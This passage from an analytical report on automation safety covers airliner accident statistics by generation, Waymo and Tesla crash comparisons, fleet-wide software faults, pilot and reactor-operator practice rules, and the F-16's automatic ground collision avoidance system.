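Elvik and Voll also estimated how many deaths to expect in 2011. Their model predicted 0.171 fatal accidents a year. For the number of deaths per fatal accident, they could use 5.89 (from the trend line), 3.52 (the average for the whole period) or 1.92 (the median of the five-year averages). Their estimate therefore ranged from 0.33 to 1.01 deaths a year. This threefold difference comes entirely from uncertainty about how severe the next accident will be.

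The claim about severity becomes harder to test as a system becomes safer, because there are fewer accidents from which to estimate an average. Chance therefore influences recent averages more than old ones. For example, a disaster that would hardly show among thirty accidents looks like a sharp rise in severity among three.

### Airliners by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations, largely by their cockpit technology. The accident rates in the table are ten-year averages per million flights. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

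| Generation | Typical technology | Fatal accidents | Hull losses | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 | about 1981 |
| 2 (from 1964) | Better autopilots, automatic thrust | 1.11 | 3.24 | about 2008 |
| 3 (from 1980) | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4 (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire with limits on what the aircraft will do | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

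Only the last two rows cover the same years. Over that decade, the most automated jets had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight as the previous generation.

Automation does not explain the whole gap. Newer aircraft also have newer engines and structures, and they may fly more often for well-run airlines. The airline makes a large difference to the accident rate. In 2025, members of IATA, the airlines' trade association, had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09 (IATA, 2026), a larger gap than the one between the two newest generations of aircraft. Airbus attributes part of the difference between generations to regulation, training and safety culture. It also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025.

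The generations are also an imperfect measure of automation. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two MCAS crashes count as accidents in the less automated group.

Loss of control in flight, the category that best fits worries about pilots' fading skills, was the largest cause of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025, at 32%. This share is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how quickly other kinds of accidents declined. Over the past twenty years, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 72%, while the rate of fatal accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle fell by 94%. If the two had started out equally common, loss of control would now be nearly five times as common, even though it had become much rarer.

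Loss of control is 91% less frequent on fourth-generation aircraft than on third-generation ones, and Airbus counts no fatal case on the fourth generation in the last ten years, a period that no longer includes Flight 447. So the aircraft that pilots fly by hand least are not the ones that most often go out of control. Their pilots may still be worse at recovering, but the limits built into the flight controls could be preventing so many stalls that this hardly affects the accident rate.

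### Deaths per crash

Airbus gives accident rates, not deaths per accident, so its figures do not directly show whether crashes have become deadlier. Deaths per fatal accident can also change sharply from one year to the next. *IATA Safety Report 2025* (newmobility.news, 2026) gives IATA totals of 54 accidents in 2024 and 51 in 2025, while fatal accidents rose from seven to eight and deaths from 244 to 394. Deaths per fatal accident rose about 41%, from 35 to 49.

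These figures fit the expected pattern of fewer but worse accidents only because of one crash. Of the deaths in 2025, 241 were on Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed soon after take-off. Without that crash, the average for 2025 would have been 22, 37% lower than the year before.

Classification decisions can affect measured severity just as much. Airbus leaves the Air India crash out of its statistics because investigators have not yet established the cause. The three fatal accidents it includes for 2025 killed 83 people, counting those on the ground and in a helicopter, an average of about 28 per accident. Adding the Air India crash, which killed 260 people on board and on the ground, would raise the average to 86 but barely change the accident rate for fourth-generation aircraft.

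Definitions also differ between sources and over time. Airbus covers mostly Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers, and counts an accident as fatal if someone was seriously injured, even if nobody died. IATA widened its definition in 2023 to include accidents whose victims were on the ground or in another aircraft. In one of the 2025 accidents, a cargo 747 left the runway and killed two people in a vehicle. Including more accidents with few deaths lowers the average number of deaths per accident without making flying any safer.

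Figures for deaths per fatal crash over a long period would need two further corrections. Larger aircraft put more people at risk in each accident, so deaths can rise even if the same share of those on board die. Better crash protection can also raise the average, because if fire-resistant cabins and faster evacuation save everyone in the milder crashes, those crashes no longer count as fatal and the average includes only the worst ones.

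An average taken over fatal accidents leaves out accidents that everyone survives. In 2025, for example, all 176 people on board an Airbus A321 escaped a fire that destroyed it on the ground, and all 80 people on board a CRJ-900 survived a hard landing that destroyed it. A better measure would be the share of people on board who die, averaged over every accident that destroys an aircraft.

Airbus's figures allow a rough comparison of severity, using the ratio of fatal accidents to hull losses. Leaving out accidents that killed only people on the ground, there were about 30 fatal accidents for every 100 hull losses on third-generation aircraft and about 20 on fourth-generation aircraft, the most automated. The two counts only partly overlap, and the fourth-generation figure is based on about five fatal accidents at most. The ratio also counts a crash that kills one person the same as one that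 kills 300. The comparison gives no sign that accidents on the most automated aircraft are harder to survive, but it could easily miss a moderate difference.

### What the records can settle

The records indicate that disasters have not become more common in rail or aviation as automation has spread. The count of rail accidents with five or more deaths shows this directly. For aviation, it can be inferred from how rare fatal accidents of any size have become. Even if every fatal accident on a fourth-generation jet were a disaster, there would be only 0.04 disasters per million flights. Second-generation jets could have had a lower disaster rate only if fewer than about one in 28 of their fatal accidents was a disaster. The argument is weaker for third-generation jets, which had fatal accidents only 3.5 times as often as fourth-generation jets.

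The rail and aviation accident records cannot show what would have happened without automation, because it arrived together with better engines, training, track and air traffic control, and no country kept a comparable railway or airline unautomated. Automation may account for most of the decline in disasters, or it may have caused a few while the other improvements prevented more.

It is still unclear whether the average accident has become deadlier. The rail data do not support the idea, but even a doubling in deaths per accident would probably not show up in them. The aviation figures depend too much on single crashes and changing definitions to settle the question.

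The accident records cannot be used to test whether a given automation failure is now more likely to end in harm, which is the claim closest to Bainbridge's argument. They omit failures that crews or drivers caught, so the accident rate could fall even if people had become worse at recovering from failures. Testing the claim would require counting the failures that ended safely too, as French investigators did on a small scale for blocked speed probes.

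The harm from a single train or aircraft failure is also limited. A crash can kill the people on board and some people nearby, but it does not usually cause crashes elsewhere, whereas a failing power line can overload other lines. A good record in rail and aviation therefore offers little reassurance about systems in which one fault can spread.

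## Crashes of automated and human-driven cars compared

Automated and human-driven cars use the same streets at the same time, so researchers can compare their crashes. They have to treat two kinds of automation separately. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, explains the usual classification. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, assist a driver who must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. Level 4 systems do all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city, and need nobody at the wheel.

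Bainbridge's takeover problem applies fully only to cars that a human must monitor, which include level 2 cars and level 4 prototypes with a test driver. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't have to monitor the car or keep up any driving skill. Remote staff sometimes advise driverless cars, but they don't normally have to step in within seconds to prevent a crash.

### Cars that need a watching human

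On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel. The NTSB found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for a second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving.

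Both decisions left emergency braking to the employee. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, which laboratory experiments had demonstrated 25 years earlier. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

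Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system used by ordinary drivers. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a damaged freeway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. The NTSB concluded that he had relied too much on the system and had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed a broader investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half as unrelated or poorly documented. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could tell how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot did too little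 to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled over two million cars to add warnings and checks on drivers' attention. Because updated cars had also crashed, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into that remedy on the day it closed its earlier inquiry. In October 2025, the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using a more advanced system, which also requires supervision, had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

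These investigations are good evidence that people supervising a car can miss hazards they would probably have seen while driving, but like other accident records, they cannot show how often that happens. Tesla reports fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it, but people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute found no clear evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented crashes. A given failure is plausibly more dangerous in a supervised car, but the data do not show whether supervised cars have more severe crashes overall.

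### How Waymo makes its comparison

The evidence on driverless cars comes mostly from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it publishes its mileage. Waymo has had to report even minor contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so comparing crash counts would be unfair to Waymo. The company therefore focuses its safety dashboard on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

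The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100 miles. A Waymo that crashes with someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as each of those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles.

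Waymo also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and correcting for this raises the human drivers' injury-crash rate by nearly half. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, although that figure was based on about two such crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

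By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The dashboard gives the reduction in each kind of crash as both a percentage and a number, from which the underlying counts can be calculated. For example, 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.8%, so human drivers would have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.948) and Waymo had about three.

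| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Serious crashes per 100 injury crashes | 5.7 | 1.6 | |

The dashboard's other figures are consistent with these. Its rates for individual cities imply two serious crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere. Its breakdown by crash type lists 79 airbag crashes and 167 injury crashes. The injury list has no entry for head-on collisions, which may explain most of the gap between 167 and 183.

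### Whether the remaining crashes are worse

Serious crashes make up a smaller share of injury crashes for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. The share would be larger if driverless cars had rarer but worse crashes. Waymo had three serious crashes. At the human share of 5.7%, it would have had about ten, and the probability of three or fewer would be under 1%. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the human share would be even higher, at 8.3%.

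Three is a very small number. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, and records it as unknown until then. The figures Waymo (2026) published in March, for 170 million miles, also imply about three serious crashes. Waymo therefore seems to have counted none in the next 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had more than 20. The drop may be partly real improvement and partly delay in getting the reports. About seven missing cases would bring Waymo's share up to the human one.

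The airbag data are less favourable to Waymo, whose crashes are much rarer than human drivers' by this measure but not clearly milder. For every 100 injury crashes, Waymo had 44 crashes in which an airbag deployed. Human drivers had 43 with the correction for unreported crashes and 63 without it.

The types of crash that remain help to explain why so few are serious. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have, and 97% fewer that involve only one vehicle. But it has only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so these make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers. In these, another driver has usually run into the Waymo. Automation seems to have removed a larger share of serious crashes than of minor ones in Waymo's case, which lowers mean severity.

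Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever caused it, and other drivers probably cause most of them, so this comparison does not measure automation failures specifically. A crash in which a driver hits a Waymo stopped at a red light is not evidence of how badly Waymo's software can fail. To find out whether the software's errors have become more severe, researchers would need to separate the crashes it caused from the rest and track how severe they are as the software improves. There may be too few of these crashes so far to do that.

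### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because its cars have not driven far enough for a useful comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from IIHS, reports that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas studied, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The number of deaths would be lower, because a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle. The US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles implies roughly three deaths over the same distance.

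Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes during this time. In January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, and another vehicle then hit him. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes as often as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. If the true count is three, the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. This points towards fewer deaths but does not establish it. Even if there had been no fatal crashes, the 3/*n* rule would show only that Waymo's rate was no more than about half the human rate.

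The serious-injury figures are a reason to expect fewer deaths, and driverless cars have no driver who could get drunk or fall asleep. But a rare but deadly software fault could go undetected for hundreds of millions of miles.

### Independent checks and other companies

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. It also reports that the cars use only mapped city roads. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the results may not apply to places that do.

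Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each one. This avoided the need for Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes judged "yes" or "maybe" over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in police records. Injury crashes were 81% rarer. Outside Austin, the overall reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. Austin showed practically no reduction, but Waymo had driven little there.

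The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction. Teoh and colleagues estimate only 1.27, mainly because they averaged over the whole urban area instead of giving more weight to the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues' benchmark implies 76%. Both methods find a large benefit, but its exact size is uncertain.

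Another objection is that human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and cites on its dashboard, also compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap. The comparison still includes impaired and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

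Empty cars make severity harder to compare because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 were empty. Two thirds of the 64 crashes caused no injury, compared with 58% of human drivers' crashes, but the share was 55% among the 33 occupied Waymos. The empty cars can explain the whole difference in this small sample.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a smaller effect in a different selection of crashes from all the driverless operators, with empty cars accounting for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes caused an injury. Empty cars are less likely to explain why so few of Waymo's injury crashes are *serious*, since having no one in the car prevents minor injuries as well as serious ones.

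Jang compared the share of crashes that each type accounts for, which does not require mileage data. Using a language model to classify the companies' descriptions, Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle. This supports Waymo's own breakdown. Jang also found that companies often tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after minor damage, so using towing as a sign of severity can make trivial crashes look serious.

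There is much less evidence about other companies, and Waymo's results may not apply to them. *Rise of the machines* includes 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police involving driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but it has no mileage to calculate a crash rate from. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California mileage records and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, but it had only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise.

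### Faults shared by a fleet

A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her before stopping. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

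A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would probably check where she was before driving on. The manoeuvre was a safety measure, but here it probably made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and one reason the state gave was that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

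In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Nobody drives enough in a lifetime to expect such a crash. But Waymo was driving over four million miles a week by March 2026, and at that rate a fault this rare would cause a crash every two and a half to 25 weeks. A larger fleet gives the company less time to find and correct a fault before it harms several people, even though the fault is no more likely per mile.

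Many automated cars can also depend on the same remote staff for backup. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and had passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that replies were delayed.

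Suppose that 50 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If ten cars send requests every minute, each gets an answer immediately. If 1,000 send requests at once, the last ones wait 20 minutes. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, which is a common-cause failure of the cars and their backup. Driverless operation had moved some of the dependence on people to an office, where a shortage of staff mattered more than a loss of driving skill.

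One software update can also correct the behaviour of every car in a fleet, provided that the update works. In autumn 2025, people reported that Waymo's cars were passing school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo had updated the software in more than 3,000 cars by 17 November. Waymo filed a formal recall in December.

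The violations continued, and Austin's school district knew of 20 by early December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*) and 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

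In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The problem had not gone away, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because Waymo's mileage was growing and the period after the update may have been longer than the one before. NHTSA kept the total confidential, and Waymo said it had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in a comparison of crashes.

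Waymo's cars also shared a weakness in handling closed freeway lanes. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026, and Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country.

In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for this fault, and its remedy was to keep them off freeways until it was confident they could handle closed lanes. It also recalled them because they did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to, a problem for which it had no remedy yet. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the immediate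 danger from closed lanes, but the good record on Waymo's dashboard comes entirely from surface streets, so it is weak evidence about how safe the cars will be when they return to freeways.

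## Keeping operators in practice and automating recovery

Waymo's good record comes from cars that never ask a passenger to take the wheel, but most automated systems still depend on a person when something goes wrong. Their owners can make recovery more likely by keeping that person in practice or by automating it.

### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they had to provide a simulator. Operators can learn how a plant behaves in general on a crude simulator, but they can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one.

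A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies, for instance by working through rare events that only the trainer knew about. Procedures cannot cover every case, so operators have to fill the gaps, and she thought it ironic to train them to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Operators also have to notice the failure. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a machine whose performance declines gradually is hard to supervise. These systems should also monitor for unusual changes that their own corrections might hide. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, the controller could sound an alarm when it has to keep adding liquid to hold the level steady.

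Bainbridge rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one experiment she cited, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### What the practice rules count

A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, according to *Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning. Ordinary shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but give them little practice with emergencies, a gap that other rules help to fill. Gan and Gan note that operators must also pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every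 year.

US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days (eCFR's *Pilot qualification* gives the full rule). They may use a simulator for these, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that relief pilots on international flights routinely do. The rule requires no practice at high altitude. The pilot flying Air France 447 had recently made more than twice as many landings as the US rule requires.

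The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low and to emphasise manual flying in training. This could do little for skills at cruising altitude, because airlines have to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. Pilots need a simulator to practise flying by hand at those altitudes.

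Three years later, auditors found that the FAA did not know whether its advice had led to more manual flying. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes visits to nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of the nine limited it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how long pilots had to fly manually.

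Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis had checked the figure. A pilot who carried out evaluations for the agency said most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded. Without better records, the FAA could not tell whether pilots were getting enough practice.

It is also unclear how much practice would be enough. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, writes that regulators still do not specifically require regular manual flying practice between annual checks. Leonidov assumes that skill decays exponentially, that pilots lose 30% of the cognitive skills for manual flying in four months, and that they need to keep at least 80%. On those assumptions, they would need to practice about every two and a half months. But Leonidov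 attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, whose simulator study could not measure a decline because it had no earlier scores for comparison.

### Training for stalls and surprises

Flight 447 was one of two fatal crashes in 2009 in which pilots mishandled a stall; the other was the crash of a turboprop near Buffalo, New York. In November 2013 the FAA issued a rule that gave US airlines until 2019 to add several manual exercises to their simulator training. These include recovering from a full stall, flying just above the speed that triggers the stall warning, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying arrivals and departures by hand.

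These exercises address the gaps in the Flight 447 copilots' training much more directly than a rule about landings does. However, a pilot who can recover from a stall in a scheduled exercise may not recognise one that comes without warning. According to the Inspector General's report, a 2013 NASA study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested pilots on abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The study found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. If so, a test in which the pilot knows what is coming will overestimate the recovery probability.

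In Casner's study, refresher practice with puzzling instrument readings made no apparent difference to diagnosis. The Flight Safety Foundation's pilots fell below the required standard even though 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Practice in one kind of manual flying evidently does not guarantee skill in another.

Bainbridge recommended training with realistic scenarios and unexpected failures, which should transfer better. Leonidov reports that such training has worked, but one of the three sources cited is Bainbridge's own paper, which did not test any training. Fatal loss-of-control accidents have become much rarer over the past twenty years, but this does not show that the new training works, because it became compulsory only in 2019 and newer aircraft with better protection were coming into use over the same period.

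### Automatic shutdown

Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended letting the machine stop it. Filling a petrol tank is a good example. If a switch cuts off the flow by mistake, the ship has to wait, but nobody is in danger and staff have time to investigate. (Somebody still has to make sure the switch works, as Buncefield showed.)

Out-of-practice operators are also more useful when stopping the automation causes little disruption, because they can act on weaker suspicions. In Gan and Gan's model, when the best checker first fails, the reviewers using it catch 21.5% of errors if they accept false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they accept them on 20%, with no extra skill.

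Automatic shutdown is much less useful when stopping creates a hazard. An aircraft has to keep flying. Waymo's cars blocked traffic when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut, and the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. In such cases the machine has to return the system to a safe condition without stopping it.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the forces of a sharp turn. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with NASA and the US Air Force, which began using it in 2014. The system acts as the pilot's backup, reversing the usual arrangement in which a person backs up the machine.

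Earlier systems mainly warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings were not enough because false alarms can reduce trust, an unconscious pilot cannot respond, and a conscious one may misunderstand the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre.

NASA's project manager, Mark Skoog, describes the logic of Auto GCAS in a presentation, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*:

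1. The computer estimates the aircraft's position and motion, and scans a digital map of the terrain around its projected path.
2. It simplifies the terrain into a profile, using the highest point at each distance.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery, which consists of a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times normal gravity and a climb.
4. At the last moment when this recovery would still clear the ground, the autopilot takes over and carries it out. It then returns control to the pilot.

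The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the mission, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it cannot prevent collisions while it is off. The software also checks its own data and operation so that a fault does not trigger a dangerous manoeuvre.

Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit to find out how late the system should act. They also rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Engineers then defined a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would no longer find a recovery annoying and the last moment it would work.

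Measuring this margin in time works better than measuring it in height. Suppose the system acts 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft descending at 200 metres a second loses 300 metres in that time, while one descending at 20 metres a second loses only 30. With a fixed margin of 300 metres, the system would interrupt the slower descent 15 seconds before it had to.

By 2009 the research programme had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight. Lockheed credits Auto GCAS, the system in service, with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that a company executive gave these figures as minimums when announcing that Israel would install the system. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight in Arizona. Auto GCAS began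 the recovery, and the student then woke up and pulled up harder.

This is good evidence that automation can recover from an emergency when the pilot cannot. The total number of saves is less certain, because some of the pilots might have pulled up in time without help and because the counts come from the system's developers. Comparing collisions per flight hour on aircraft with and without Auto GCAS would give a better estimate of its effect.

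Auto GCAS protects only against the hazard it was designed for, flying into the ground. It does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Engineers have tested a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, but it needs a suitable data link between aircraft.

Pilots can also make the recovery fail by overriding it. According to NLR, the test team at first let them override it at any time, but found that even a slight override in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The version in service still has an override. Removing it would prevent such mistakes, but would leave the pilot unable to stop the system from making a wrong manoeuvre.

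### Whether another layer helps

Every added safety system can fail in its own way, as MCAS did when a single sensor gave it bad data. People may also take more risks once they have a backup, as some Norwegian train drivers did. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could fly more aggressively with Auto GCAS. The system's display has two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and pilots could use them to judge how much closer they can go. The researchers interviewed 15 test pilots but did not measure whether anyone flew differently.

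To compare these dangers, suppose that an airline has 100 emergencies in every million flights, and that its pilots recover from 90% of them unaided. The airline then installs an automatic system that recovers from 98% of the emergencies that pilots mishandle.

| Situation | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots alone | 10 |
| Automatic recovery added, pilots as good as before | 0.2 |
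| Automatic recovery added, pilots recover from only 50% | 1 |
| The same, but one fault defeats both in 5% of emergencies | 6 |

Even if reliance makes pilots five times as likely to fail, the extra layer still cuts accidents by 90%. A shared fault is worse because it removes most of the benefit. The new system can also cause accidents itself. Nine per million flights would cancel the gain in the third row, and four would cancel it in the last row.

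The faster decline in European rail accidents that begin with a missed signal supports the case for a separate layer, but the figures do not show whether independent layers work better than layers that share a weakness.

Automatic protection is hard to make independent of the faults that confuse pilots. Flight 447 lost its stall protection because of the same blocked probes that confused the crew. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and the terrain map, so it may fail when the pilot most needs it. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed in bad weather in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed and the pilot lost the primary flight instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A fault like that could disorient the pilot and leave an automatic recovery system without the aircraft's position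 at the same time.

### Choosing between practice and automation

The right response to a failure often depends on how much time is available. If a failure does its damage within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. When the time available falls between these two cases, a well-rehearsed response can give operators more time. If the emergency requires more actions than a person can perform, the machine should perform some of them.

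Designers also have to be able to describe the hazard in advance. A computer can calculate whether an aircraft will hit a mapped hill, but an unfamiliar combination of faults may require someone to work out what is wrong before choosing a response. Practice in diagnosis is more useful in such cases, as long as the process allows enough time. A safe way to stop can provide that time, so automatic shutdown and skilled operators often work well together.

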